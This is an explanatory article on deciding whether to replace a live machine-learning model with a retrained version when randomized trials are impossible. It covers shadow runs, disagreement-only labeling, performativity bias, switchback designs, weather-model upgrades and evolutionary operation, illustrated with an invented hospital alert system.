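# How to validate a model update when there is only one deployment and it cannot be randomized

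## Why a single live system is hard to test

Many organizations run a machine-learning model inside one working system, such as a hospital's alert software, a chemical plant's controller or a city's dispatch service. Patients, equipment and working habits change, so the organization occasionally retrains the model and must decide whether to replace the version in live use (the *incumbent*) with the retrained version (the *candidate*). A candidate can be worse than the incumbent. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) identifies this risk in every update of a hospital model.

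The usual way to find out whether a new version changes outcomes is a randomized experiment. Chance decides which people or sites get each version, so the groups are otherwise alike on average, and a difference in outcomes too large to be luck must come from the version. Such trials are slow and expensive, and *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) notes that models change too often for anyone to repeat the trial at each update. An organization with only one system may be unable to run even the first trial. It has to rely on other evidence, such as small live changes, switches between versions over time, monitoring, and *shadow running*, in which the new version scores live cases while staff act only on the current one's outputs.

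### The decision

The organization can keep the incumbent, adopt the candidate, or gather more evidence. Each week of testing delays the improvement if the candidate is better, and live testing exposes people to a worse system for as long as it runs if the candidate is worse.

Before any test, the operator should set a *tolerance*, the largest worsening it will accept. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) expresses the decision in terms of this tolerance, ε, and Δ, the candidate's average loss minus the incumbent's. Loss is a number that scores each mistake, so a positive Δ means the candidate is worse. The operator can promote the candidate once there is evidence that Δ < ε, or block it once there is evidence that Δ > 0. Until then, the test continues. The two ranges overlap deliberately, because a candidate with Δ between zero and ε is worse only by an amount the operator has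 already agreed to accept. If ε were zero, no finite amount of data could reliably clear a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent. The operator has to choose ε by judging how much harm is acceptable, which statistics cannot determine.

In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) want a changed system compared head to head with the version it would replace, against criteria set in advance. How much evidence they ask for depends on the plausible harm, how many patients and decisions the change affects, how closely clinicians oversee the system, and how quickly staff could reverse the change. They would accept an offline comparison and a monitored rollout for a narrow, low-risk change, but would require a test in the real workflow for a broad, risky change that is hard to undo.

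Any such test can raise a *false alarm*, finding harm when nothing has got worse, or miss a harm that exists. (False alerts that an alert system raises about individual patients are a separate matter.) A test's *power* is the probability that it detects a difference of a stated size when that difference exists. If a test has low power, finding no harm is only weak evidence that there is none.

### An invented hospital

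A hypothetical hospital has an alert system that scores 1,000 admissions a week and one response team that answers every alert. Each week, 30 of these patients (3%) have a serious adverse event. For 50 patients a week (5%), either the current model or the candidate update would raise an alert, but not both.

The scale is realistic, if a little large. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* reports a one-year trial in which 2,906 of 35,627 ward admissions triggered an alert. The trial averaged about 685 admissions a week.

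With the invented figures, evidence accumulates slowly because the update directly changes the alerts for only 50 patients a week. If those patients were no riskier than the rest, they would account for one or two of the week's 30 events, while chance alone would move the weekly total up or down by about five. The 50 may be riskier than average, but the signal is still small relative to the noise, and the smaller that ratio is, the longer a test must run.

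### Why the hospital cannot simply split its patients

If the hospital assigned each patient to one version at random and the candidate raised more alerts, the response team would spend more of its time on the candidate's patients, and the incumbent's patients would wait longer. The incumbent would look worse than it is when it runs alone. The candidate's results would also be misleading, because it would face a different queue if it served the whole hospital.

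Statisticians call it *interference* when one subject's assignment affects another's outcome. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) gives the example of a ride-hailing company that tests a new pricing algorithm on some of a city's drivers. Those drivers change their behavior, which changes conditions for the drivers still on the old prices. Practitioners therefore treat the whole city as a single unit.

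Staff can also carry what they learn from one group to the other. *Effect of Automated Telephone Infectious Disease Consultations to Nonacademic Hospitals*, a trial of specialist advice on bloodstream infections, ruled out randomizing individual patients because physicians who received the advice for one patient would probably have used it on the next. Randomizing the staff instead works only if the two groups of staff stay apart. In *The effect of proactive versus reactive treatment of hypotension on postoperative disability*, a protocol for a trial in surgery, the anaesthesia teams change every day, so it is impossible to keep separate staff for each approach. If the two approaches blend, the planned fallback is a before-and-after comparison.

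Some systems have only one control point. For example, two versions of a plant controller cannot set the same valve at the same time. Legal and ethical rules may also forbid an organization to experiment on people without their consent. Feng and colleagues observe that the statistically best way to measure a live model would be to withhold its predictions for a random subset of patients. But they say that the ethics of this need examination, and that hospital quality improvement typically considers only minor variations on standard care.

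These obstacles are common but not universal, so an organization should check that they apply before it settles for weaker evidence. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial that could randomize clinicians because they worked independently in separate consultation rooms. In *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* (2021), Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues built quick randomized tests of alert designs into a health-record system.

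### Why higher accuracy on stored data does not settle the matter

Running both versions on past cases and keeping the more accurate one can mislead, partly because developers usually try many candidates and put forward the best scorer, and the best of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) measured this effect by accepting every update that showed any gain on the data used to choose it, then scoring the accepted updates on data set aside from the start. Across five collections of tasks, 12.5% to 25.6% of the accepted updates were false improvements, meaning they were equal to or worse than the old model. The share was 38% to 64% where the apparent gain was half a percentage point or less, and 0% to 4% where it exceeded two points. *MedAdaptAgent* (2026), on adapting medical imaging models to new sites, found a similar problem on a smaller scale. Choosing the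 highest scorer on the labeled selection data produced 13 harmful replacements in 52 decisions, and comparing each proposal with the existing model reduced the number to nine.

Better statistics can largely prevent false improvements. Sunaryono's stricter rule, which tests each update on data that wasn't used to select it and requires a minimum gain, reduced their rate to 1.7% or less. The more fundamental problem is that accuracy is not the goal.

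Chen and Oberst simulate an alert system with four types of patient and show that a more accurate model can lead to fewer survivors. They assume that the patients most likely to fall ill gain little from an alert because clinicians are already watching them. One model alerts on that group and one other. Calculated from the simulation's inputs, it predicts disease correctly 62.5% of the time, and about 48% of patients survive. A second model alerts on everyone except the patients most likely to fall ill. It is correct 47.5% of the time, and about 71% survive. Chen and Oberst chose these numbers to make a point, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in practice. Their model of the alert system also includes how far staff will trust the candidate model once they have worked with it, which no stored dataset contains. A good result on other hospitals' data doesn't provide that information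 either. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* that a model's usefulness depends on what local staff do with its output.

Stored data from a live system also suffer from *performativity*, which means that a model's outputs change the outcomes used to judge it. Feng and colleagues describe an alert for dangerously low blood pressure. Staff respond with fluids or drugs, and the episode does not occur. The record then shows an alert with no event, which looks like a false alarm even though the alert may have prevented the episode. According to Feng and colleagues, the more effective the model is, the faster its performance will appear to decay. Shadow running has the same problem because the incumbent model's alerts still affect the outcomes.

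The live model's effects can also bias the candidate model. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical risk score that correctly marks a certain drug as dangerous. Doctors take patients off the drug, and emergency admissions fall. A new score fitted to the patients' original prescriptions and later outcomes would underestimate the drug's danger. If it replaced the old score, doctors would have less reason to stop the drug.

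Performativity can also make a model look better than it is. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer center that reserves palliative radiotherapy for the patients whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumors lose the treatment, although their tumors respond to it best. They die sooner, as predicted, and the model separates short from long survivors at least as well as before. So neither good nor falling accuracy after deployment proves whether a model is helping or doing harm.

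### Why a before-and-after comparison can mislead

The organization could instead make the switch and compare outcomes before and after, which is common. According to *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, most studies of hospital early-warning scores report associations or before-and-after comparisons, and a recent review found only one trial that randomized patients.

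A before-and-after comparison mixes the effect of the update with the effects of everything else that changed at about the same time. *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system* followed an emergency department whose hospital replaced its database of drug alerts in May 2019. Alerts rose from 12.6% to 14.1% of orders, and the share that physicians overrode rose from 60.8% to 67.4%. The new database is a plausible cause of the extra alerts. The rise in overrides is harder to explain, since the study's data ran to December 2020, well into the pandemic, and physicians may have had other reasons to override alerts. In the invented hospital, a candidate that went live just after a bad influenza season would appear to save lives. And if a run of bad weeks had prompted the retraining, some recovery would probably have followed anyway.

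Three properties of data collected over time make matters worse:

- *Autocorrelation* is the tendency of measurements close together in time to resemble each other. A staff shortage or an outbreak lasts for weeks, so ten consecutive weeks hold less information than ten unrelated ones. A formula that treats them as unrelated will usually raise too many false alarms.
- *Carryover* is the effect of one version persisting after the system has switched to the other. Nurses who have learned to ignore the incumbent's alerts may go on ignoring alerts for some time under the candidate. The delay varies greatly between systems: Bojinov and colleagues cite one or two hours for surge pricing in ride-hailing, while a habit on a ward could last for months.
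- Repeated looks at the data inflate the error rate. A standard test with a 5% false-alarm rate keeps that rate for one planned analysis. If the hospital analyzes the growing data ten times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant result, the rate rises to about 19%. Balachandran points out that operators of live systems do check continuously and act at once, so they need *anytime-valid* methods, which keep their stated error rate however often anyone looks and whenever the test stops.

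### What can still be randomized

An organization that says its system "cannot be randomized" usually means that it cannot randomize people or sites, but it may still be able to randomize time periods. *Normosol-R vs Lactated Ringers in the Critically Ill* (Qian, Brown and colleagues, 2025) compared two intravenous fluids in a single intensive care unit by switching the whole unit between them each month for eight months. The trial enrolled 2,084 patients under a waiver of informed consent, without allocating them individually. A single computer draw decided which fluid was used in even months, so only two schedules were possible, and an unrelated monthly pattern could have favored either fluid. *TARGET Protein*, the analysis plan for a feeding trial in eight units, explains that randomizing the order of treatments controls for the effects of particular periods. In that trial, half the units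 followed the opposite order from the other half. A single unit has no other unit to follow the opposite order, so it needs many random draws to get comparable protection.

An organization's options therefore depend on how often it can switch versions. If switching is quick and easy, it can randomly assign a version to each hour, day or week, which is called a *switchback experiment*. Bojinov and colleagues give the example of a two-week test with hourly periods, 336 in total. The estimates become more precise as the number of random assignments grows, so a hospital that could switch only weekly would need a far longer test. Carryover from one period to the next may also rule out short periods.

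Frequent switching is often impractical because staff need retraining or engineers must recheck the equipment each time. The organization may still manage a few planned changes. *The way in which a physiotherapy service is structured* reports a trial in a surgical intensive care unit that ran three weeks of usual care, then three weeks of a new protocol. The trial took in no new patients for about three weeks, when no elective surgery was scheduled, and then repeated both periods. With so few switches, the evidence for an effect depends largely on whether the outcome changes each time the treatment is introduced and reverts when it is withdrawn.

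Sometimes an organization can switch only once, as when a vendor withdraws the old version on a fixed date. The organization must then estimate how the old version would have performed had it stayed, using its past record and any comparable wards or plants that did not change. The hypothetical hospital could face this problem simply because its contract does not require the vendor to keep the old version available, a point worth settling before the retraining starts.

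## Comparing the two models on the same cases before the switch

A shadow run, which medical researchers often call a *silent trial*, records both versions' outputs on the same live cases while hiding the candidate's from staff. It is usually the first test of an update because a bad candidate cannot hurt anyone in it. A shadow run shows how often the two versions differ and, under conditions that many hospitals do not meet, which one is more accurate. It cannot show how staff would respond to the candidate's alerts, since they never see them.

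### Setting up a shadow run

Before the run, the operator freezes the candidate so that the version tested is the version that would go live. The operator also writes down the tolerance, the loss for each kind of mistake and the planned length of the run.

Engineers then connect the candidate to the live data feed, where it should receive the same raw data as the incumbent but prepare them with its own code. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, studied models that detect network attacks. When they ran retrained models on the incumbent's old data preparation, the updates looked more harmful than they were. The average harm under heavy drift disappeared once each candidate had its own data preparation. Candidates trained on 2,000 examples per class were also 0.4 to 1.7 points more accurate than those trained on 512, depending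 on the dataset. A poor result in a shadow run may therefore reflect a mistake in building the candidate, and the team should rule that out before concluding that retraining was a bad idea.

For each case, the system stores both models' outputs, the time and the data available then. Staff often correct or complete hospital records later, and a candidate scored on the completed record would have information that the incumbent lacked. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a run of this kind at a children's hospital. Over six months, a model predicted the patient's length of stay at each of 1,052 admissions, and the hospital stored the predictions and hid them from clinicians until the actual lengths of stay were known.

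The operator can learn from the disagreements before any outcomes arrive by counting them and asking a clinician to read some. If a laboratory starts reporting a test in different units and only one version handles the change, the number of disagreements will jump. The operator can also use the results of a shadow run to configure the software and prepare the formal safety case, as a British team did in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*. Hospital governance teams could approve that run as a service evaluation because it did not change patients' care.

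There is little agreement on how to do this. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published from 2015 to 2025. Researchers' methods and aims varied widely, and the review found no formal guidelines. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a later review, reached a similar conclusion.

### Why only the disagreements matter

Suppose each output is either "alert" or "no alert", and a false alert and a missed event each count as a loss of 1. For each patient, let D be the candidate's loss minus the incumbent's, and let Δ be the average of D over all patients. If both versions give the same output for a patient, they are both right or both wrong, so D is zero and that patient adds nothing to Δ, whether or not the event occurs.

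If the versions disagree, D lies between −B and B, where B is the largest loss that a single case can carry. Disagreements make up a fraction ρ of all cases, so

|Δ| ≤ B × ρ.

In the invented hospital, ρ is 5% (the models disagree on 50 of 1,000 admissions) and B is 1, so the candidate's error rate must be within 5 percentage points of the incumbent's. The hospital can calculate this range before looking up any outcomes, then use the outcomes to narrow it. Because there are only two possible outputs, exactly one version is right in each disagreement. If the incumbent is right in 30 of the 50 and the candidate in 20, the candidate makes ten more mistakes per 1,000 admissions, and Δ is 1 percentage point.

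The bound is weaker when some mistakes are much worse than others. A hospital that counts one missed event as equal to 20 false alerts has to set B at 20. If the two models disagree on 5% of admissions, the bound then allows a difference between them equivalent to one false alert per admission. The hospital also has to set its tolerance in false alerts per admission.

The idea of comparing two classifiers only on cases where they differ dates to a 1947 paper by McNemar, according to Balachandran, who adds a rule for deciding when to stop the comparison.

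### The DISCERN protocol

Balachandran's protocol, DISCERN, has two tiers. The first needs no outcomes. The operator counts disagreements and keeps an anytime-valid upper limit on ρ. Once B times that limit falls below the tolerance ε, the difference between the versions must also be below ε, and the operator can promote the candidate. This works for small changes, such as storing the same model's numbers at lower precision. A candidate that disagrees with the incumbent on 5% of cases should not pass this tier with a tolerance of 1 point.

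In the second tier, the operator pays for labels only for disagreements. A label is the correct answer for a case, and in a hospital getting one may require a clinician to read the patient's chart. The operator selects each disagreement for labeling with probability π and divides the resulting D by π. If π is one half, about half of the disagreements get a label and each of these counts twice, which keeps the average correct. The operator then calculates an anytime-valid interval for Δ from these values. It promotes the candidate if the whole interval is below ε and blocks it if the whole interval is above zero.

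The operator may use another model to pick out the disagreements that look most suspicious. If that model is bad, it wastes labels, but the guarantee still holds as long as every disagreement has some minimum chance of selection. The guarantee also requires that selection not depend on the outcome. A hospital that reviews cases because families complained, for example, will collect too many bad outcomes.

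The saving in labels follows from a short calculation. With B at 1, D is zero except in a fraction ρ of cases, so its variance is at most ρ. Estimating an average to within ε takes a number of cases of the order of the variance divided by ε², here ρ/ε². An operator who labels a random sample of all traffic (*uniform labeling*) has to label every one of those cases. An operator who labels only disagreements has to label a fraction ρ of them, which is ρ²/ε². With 5% disagreement and a tolerance of 1 point, the two figures are:

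- uniform labeling: 0.05 / 0.01² = 500
- disagreements only: 0.05² / 0.01² = 25

Balachandran proves that no method with the same guarantee can improve on these orders except by constant and logarithmic factors, but those factors are large. In Balachandran's tests with a 1-point tolerance, clearing a candidate took close to 20,000 times ρ labels, or about 1,000 labels at 5% disagreement. DISCERN saves clinicians a great deal of chart reading, but the invented hospital would still need at least 20 weeks to collect those labels because it has only 50 disagreements a week.

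Balachandran tested the protocol by replaying stored text, documents and images through 785 pairs of old and new models. In the main set of 4,290 replays, the interval excluded the true Δ once; the guaranteed limit was 5% of replays. The protocol caught 651 of 660 regressions of 2 points or more within 5,000 cases, taking a median of 964 cases. It raised no false alarms in 2,406 replays of candidates that were no worse than the incumbent.

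Of 1,672 replays in which the right verdict was to promote, 56% ended without any labels. In the 163 of these replays where the models disagreed on more than 1% of cases, the median number of labels was 327, compared with 2,906 for uniform labeling.

These are strong results, but most of the harmless updates were easy cases. Typical ones changed the output in at most 0.05% of cases, a hundredth of the rate in the invented hospital. Balachandran also created the serious regressions deliberately, for example by corrupting the training labels. Another of these regressions came from compressing a model by halving the rank of its final layer, which an engineer might take for a routine efficiency measure. It lowered accuracy by a median of 14 points, whereas storing the same layer at lower precision, another efficiency measure, barely reduced it.

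### What the protocol assumes

The protocol assumes that the loss from a mistake depends only on the output and the correct answer. If nurses see a risk score as well as an alert, two versions can agree on the alert but show different scores, so D may not be zero. For this case, Balachandran offers a variant that replaces the disagreement rate with the average gap between the scores. It works if a small change in the score can only cause a small change in the loss.

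A second assumption is that the mix of cases stays stable. The interval missed its moving target in 6.4% of replays when Balachandran made the mix drift smoothly, and in 15.9% when it changed in sudden bursts. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 cases reduced the misses to 0.01% of windows under smooth drift and 6.5% under bursts. The invented hospital would have to restart every two weeks, leaving only about 100 disagreements in each window. Even a stable result describes only the period of the run. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues point out that a labeled comparison measures the present difference between two models, while the operator wants to know the difference over the months ahead.

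The assumption most likely to fail in a hospital is that each case has the same correct answer whichever version is live. It holds for a stored photograph but not for a patient whose treatment depends on an alert.

### When the incumbent's alerts change the outcome

In the invented hospital, the two models disagree on 200 patients in about four weeks. The incumbent alone flags 100 of them, and the candidate alone flags the other 100. In both groups, 40% would have a serious event without treatment, and treatment halves that risk. The response team treats only the incumbent's patients, because nobody sees the candidate's alerts.

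| | Flagged by incumbent only | Flagged by candidate only |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Events if nobody were treated | 40 | 40 |
| Events in the record | 20 | 40 |
| Incumbent's apparent mistakes | 80 | 40 |
| Candidate's apparent mistakes | 20 | 60 |

The two versions are equally good, since each found 100 patients with the same risk and the same capacity to benefit. But the record shows 40 events after the candidate's alerts and 20 after the incumbent's, so the incumbent appears to have made 120 mistakes and the candidate 80. Over four weeks and 4,000 admissions, the 40 extra mistakes put Δ at −1 point, which makes the candidate look one point better than it is.

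More data would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. DISCERN would promote this candidate, and a candidate that was truly 1 point worse would look about as good as the incumbent.

When the two groups are equal in size and risk, as here, the error is ρ × r × h, where r is the untreated risk and h is the share of events that treatment prevents. In the example, this is 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.01. Shadow running therefore overstates a candidate's performance most when the incumbent's alerts prevent the most events.

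A hospital that knew h could correct the event count. With h at 0.5, the 20 events after the incumbent's alerts imply 40 without treatment, and the candidate's apparent lead disappears. Hospitals rarely know h precisely, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation over a plausible range. If h were 0.25, the 20 events would imply about 27, and the candidate would still lead by about 0.7 points. If h were 0.6, they would imply 50, and the candidate would be half a point worse. When the better model changes within the plausible range, as it does here, the shadow run has not established which one is better.

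*Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) describes a way to estimate the effect of alerts without a trial. Patients just above the alert threshold are much like patients just below it, but only the first group triggers an alert, so a difference in their outcomes is evidence of the alert's effect. If the model changes partway through, the method can still work by comparing patients who have similar risk scores under both the old and new versions. It assumes that nobody adjusts a patient's data to trigger or avoid an alert. It measures the effect of the alert itself, whether or not treatment followed, and is most convincing for patients near the threshold.

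The hospital could also score the versions on something that treatment cannot alter. For example, clinicians could judge from the data recorded before the alert whether the patient needed attention at that moment, without knowing which version raised it. *AI as an intervention* likewise recommends using silent trials to measure an early outcome that correlates with the one that matters. This removes much of the bias and lets the hospital learn which version better identifies patients in need, but the hospital still doesn't know whether more of them would recover.

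The potential damage from the bias depends on how many of the relevant patients receive treatment. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a shadow run for a program that gives rental assistance to people at risk of homelessness. In September 2022 the new model listed 100 people at high risk, while the existing process still determined who got help. Over the next year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services, and only 12 received assistance. If the assistance harmed no one, the number using those services without it would have been between 22 and 34, with 34 being the figure if it had kept all 12 recipients out of them. That range is narrow enough to show that the model was finding people at real risk. In the hospital example, by contrast, the incumbent's alerts lead to treatment for half of the patients who matter for the comparison.

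The bias favors the live model instead when its predictions are self-fulfilling. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of doctors withdrawing life-saving treatment from patients the live model predicts will die. A candidate model that predicted those patients would survive would look wrong because they died without treatment.

Alerts can also change what staff measure. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) followed BEACON, a hospital model whose predictions include respiratory failure. The testing rate was 74% within four hours of an alarm, compared with 60% in randomly chosen control periods. Some of that gap may be because patients with alarms were sicker. But if alarms prompt tests, staff will confirm more diagnoses among the patients the incumbent flags, which makes the incumbent look better. The candidate also receives new test results that it might not have had if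 it were live.

This last problem is greatest when a model chooses what evidence to collect. In *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied software agents that zoom in on parts of a screenshot before they click. They had a new model reread the views that an old model had chosen, which takes much less work than a fresh run in which the new model chooses its own. The results were close to those of a fresh run on most tasks. The new model fell short mainly where none of the old model's views contained the target, which happened in 3.7% to 18.4% of tasks. They present this analysis as exploratory, but the same problem could arise in a hospital where the two versions would have prompted different tests.

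An operator may not know whether its system has any of these problems. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a test for whether predictions influence outcomes, which a team can run while it is still labeling data, before training a model. That is too early to help with an incumbent already in use, so the operator of a live system has to start by finding out what staff do when an alert appears. If nothing they do could affect the label, the shadow comparison is probably sound.

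### Weather forecasts, which leave the weather alone

Weather forecasting meets that condition because a forecast does not change the weather. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) upgraded its machine-learned forecasting model, AIFS, from version 1.1 to version 2 on 12 May 2026. The new version had run in parallel with the old one since 14 April. Customers could receive its forecasts to check that their software could handle them, but ECMWF barred them from using the test data in operations.

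ECMWF's *Scorecard* compares the two versions over an earlier period, using forecasts of up to ten days ahead from 180 starting times, two a day from 1 January to 31 March 2026. Because both versions forecast the same weather, neither can look worse just because it was tested in a stormier week. ECMWF scores each variable separately for regions such as Europe, the tropics and the Arctic, and marks which differences are statistically significant.

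*Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 2 improved on most measures for the first five days of a forecast. Its forecasts were also less smoothed, which slightly worsened some standard measures of error, although the team considered such forecasts more useful. ECMWF adopted version 2 even though the error in Arctic temperatures near the ground rose by 30%.

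One reason was that the scores depended on what the forecasts were compared with. ECMWF starts each forecast from an *analysis*, a best estimate of the current state of the atmosphere built from observations and a physics-based model. In the scorecard's Arctic figure, each version is scored against its own starting analysis. But ECMWF was upgrading the physics-based model on the same day, so the two versions started from different analyses and were scored against different ones. When Chantry and colleagues gave both versions the new analysis, version 2 scored better. The losses in near-surface temperature were also less evident when the forecasts were compared with direct observations.

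The comparison on the new analysis was closer to ECMWF's real decision, because the old conditions were about to end and version 1.1 performed worse on the new analysis. Similarly, a hospital that replaces its record system and its alert model together should compare the candidate with how the incumbent would perform on the new records.

Chevallier, Clare and Lang (2026) report in *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2* that the physics-based upgrade improved many surface measurements by 1% to 4% but made tropical temperature forecasts 1% to 5% worse in one set of tests. A global average can hide a loss like that, just as a hospital-wide average can hide harm on one ward. DISCERN can produce a separate verdict for each group of cases, but must then apply a stricter error limit to each. In 72 replays with eight groups, it found 89% of the regressions that Balachandran had planted in particular groups.

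Even a long parallel run can miss a fault. According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), AIFS ran four times a day in a test phase from October 2023 until it went live in February 2025. Six months later, ECMWF released another version to correct a problem with the model's precipitation forecasts.

The timing of the switch also matters. The US National Weather Service (2026) arranged a parallel feed before replacing several regional forecasting models and planned to postpone the switch if significant weather was likely that day. A hospital could likewise avoid switching during an influenza wave.

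### What an earlier randomized trial can add

A shadow run provides no information about how staff would use the candidate, but a past randomized trial does for the models it included. Chen and Oberst show when the trial's results also put bounds on the effect of a model it left out. They start from a trial that randomly assigned groups of clinicians, such as whole hospitals, to one of several models or to none. An organization with a single system cannot run such a trial itself, but its vendor may have run one elsewhere. To use those results, the organization must also assume that its patients and staff resemble those in the trial.

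Chen and Oberst assume that a patient's outcome depends on the patient's condition, the model's output for that patient, and the model's overall performance. Performance is a single number, such as accuracy or the rate of false alerts, and it represents how much staff trust the model. They also assume that if the output stays the same, better performance never makes the outcome worse. For example, an alert from a reliable model should help a patient at least as much as the same alert from a model that often gives false ones.

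They also assume that one output is *neutral*, meaning that staff who receive it act as if there were no model. In an alert system, the neutral output is the absence of an alert. This assumption lets them use data from the part of the trial that had no model. It could fail if nurses trusted the model so much that they took the absence of an alert as reassurance and checked those patients less often. Such a change would also undermine the shadow comparison, because patients on whom the two versions agree could then have different outcomes under each.

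Trial data can expose a violation of either assumption. Among patients for whom two models gave the same output, worse outcomes under the better-performing model would contradict the trust assumption. Among patients for whom neither model raised an alert, any difference in outcomes would contradict the neutral-output assumption. Random variation can also produce small differences, so each check has to be a statistical test. Passing the tests doesn't prove the assumptions, and a small trial could easily miss a real violation.

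To see how the bounds work, suppose a vendor's trial compared no alerts with alerts for patients whose risk score exceeded 60. The hospital's incumbent is the model tested in the trial, and the candidate raises the threshold to 70. The numbers here are invented and ignore sampling error. Of 1,000 admissions, 20 patients score above 70, and 4 of those 20 had an event in the trial's alert group. The other 980 would get no alert from the candidate, and similar patients without alerts in the trial had 27 events. If the higher threshold makes the alerts more reliable, the 20 patients with alerts should do at least as well as they did in the trial, so the candidate should lead to at most 31 events. If the trial's alert group had 30 events per 1,000 admissions, the candidate can be at most 0.1 percentage points worse, well within a tolerance of 1 percentage point.

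The same reasoning leads to the correct choice between the two models in Chen and Oberst's simulation, where the more accurate model has the lower survival rate. The less accurate model alerts only on types of patient for whom some model in the trial also raised alerts. Calculations from the simulation's inputs show that the trial data imply a survival rate of at least 70% for this model, compared with 57% for the best model in the trial. The more accurate model alerts on a type of patient for whom no model in the trial raised an alert, so the data only narrow its survival rate to between 36% and 63%. Since that whole range is below 70%, the less accurate model can be chosen without another trial.

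Lowering a threshold is harder to evaluate. Suppose the candidate alerts on everyone who scores above 50, and 40 patients per 1,000 admissions score between 50 and 60. Nobody with a score in that range received an alert in the trial, so the trial shows how such patients do without an alert, but not how an alert would affect them. Without further assumptions, anywhere from none to all of the 40 could have an event. The possible event rates therefore span 4 percentage points, four times the tolerance. The lower threshold will probably also produce a higher share of false alerts, and if staff trust the model less as a result, the trial no longer gives a worst case for the patients above 60 either.

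No amount of past data from the same two groups can close this gap, and shadow running can't either, because an alert that nobody sees has no effect on the patient. Chen and Oberst mention that one could assume alerts do no harm apart from their effect on trust. Under that assumption, if 6 of the 40 patients had events without alerts, at most 6 would have events with them, and the range would shrink from 4 points to 0.6. But the invented hospital has only one response team, and 40 more alerts per 1,000 admissions could keep the team from sicker patients. Chen and Oberst's main advice is to design the original trial with several models that alert on different patients. A hospital without such a trial can find out what these alerts do only by letting staff act on some of them.

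## Changing the live system in small steps

During a shadow run, nobody acts on the candidate's alerts. The cautious next step is to change the live system slightly, see what happens, and go further only if the results are good. Factories have used this approach, called *evolutionary operation* (EVOP), since the 1950s to improve a running process through small, repeated, planned changes during normal production. The calculations are simple enough to do by hand, and they show that a small change is much easier to make than to evaluate. This limits how much EVOP can help someone who has to approve a model update.

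### A plant that produces information

In *Evolutionary Operation* (1957), the statistician George Box proposed the method because factories had too few technical staff to improve their processes quickly. He wanted plant workers to run the experiments themselves during ordinary production, so that a plant would produce both its product and information on how to improve it.

Engineers usually work out the settings for a new process in a laboratory or a pilot plant. A textbook chapter also titled *Evolutionary Operation* warns that these settings are at best a reasonable approximation to the best ones for the full-size plant. Similarly, a model chosen for its results on stored data may not be the best one for the live system. A conventional experiment on the plant would vary the settings widely and spoil some of the product. Box's changes are so small that the product should stay within specification.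 The method's name refers to natural selection, because the plant's operators try slight variations and keep the ones that do better.

### One phase, worked through

The operator picks two settings and chooses two test values for each, one slightly below the current value and one slightly above. The four combinations form the corners of a square, with the current settings at its centre. Running all five conditions once is called a *cycle*. The operator repeats the cycle until the results support a decision, and that decision ends the *phase*.

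Suppose the invented hospital wants its response team to reach patients sooner. It varies the alert threshold, currently a risk score of 60, and the quiet period, currently four hours, during which the system does not repeat an alert for the same patient. Each condition runs for one weekday, so a cycle takes a week. The hospital draws the order afresh every week so that no condition always falls on a Monday. After 16 weeks, the invented averages are:

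| Condition | Alert threshold | Quiet period | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 60 | 4 hours | 20.0 minutes |
| Both low | 59 | 3 hours | 22.0 minutes |
| Both high | 61 | 5 hours | 18.4 minutes |
| High threshold only | 61 | 3 hours | 19.2 minutes |
| Long quiet period only | 59 | 5 hours | 21.0 minutes |

The *main effect* of a setting is the average of the two corners where it is high minus the average of the two where it is low:

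- threshold: ½ × (18.4 + 19.2 − 22.0 − 21.0) = −2.7 minutes
- quiet period: ½ × (18.4 + 21.0 − 22.0 − 19.2) = −0.9 minutes

The *interaction* measures how much the effect of one setting depends on the other. Calculated from the same four numbers, it is ½ × (22.0 + 18.4 − 19.2 − 21.0), or 0.1 minutes, which is close to zero.

The *change in mean* is the average of all five conditions minus the average at the centre, here 20.1 − 20.0 = 0.1 minutes. It measures how much time the experiment adds on average, compared with leaving the hospital's settings alone. If the centre were already the best point, all four corners would be slower and the change in mean would be clearly positive.

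Every week contains all five conditions, so a bad influenza season slows them all by about the same amount and has little effect on the differences between them.

Staff can update the averages without storing every past result. After cycle n, the new average is the old average plus 1/n times the latest result minus the old average. In *Evolutionary Operations*, Bender, Douglass and Kramer describe a prominent information board in the plant where anyone interested can follow the figures. A first cycle gives no measure of the noise, so they start with an estimate from earlier work.

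The operator then decides whether to move, continue or stop. *Methods For Online Sequential Process Improvement* (Rutten, 2015) sets out the usual choices. If an effect is clear, the operator can make the best corner the new centre or take further steps in the same direction. If no effect is clear, the operator can run more cycles, space the settings more widely, try different settings, or conclude that the process cannot be improved further. Box gave no fixed rules for choosing. Torczon and Trosset, in *From Evolutionary Operation to Parallel Direct Search*, describe this vagueness as intentional, with the choice left to the plant manager and a committee. Later researchers wrote rules for which direction to move, but Rutten notes that these do not specify how far.

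A hospital that wanted to use the results as evidence would need to set firmer rules in advance and track a second measure, because response time alone can mislead. A higher threshold produces fewer alerts, and a team with fewer calls arrives sooner. The 2.7-minute gain may have meant missing patients who scored 60 and needed help.

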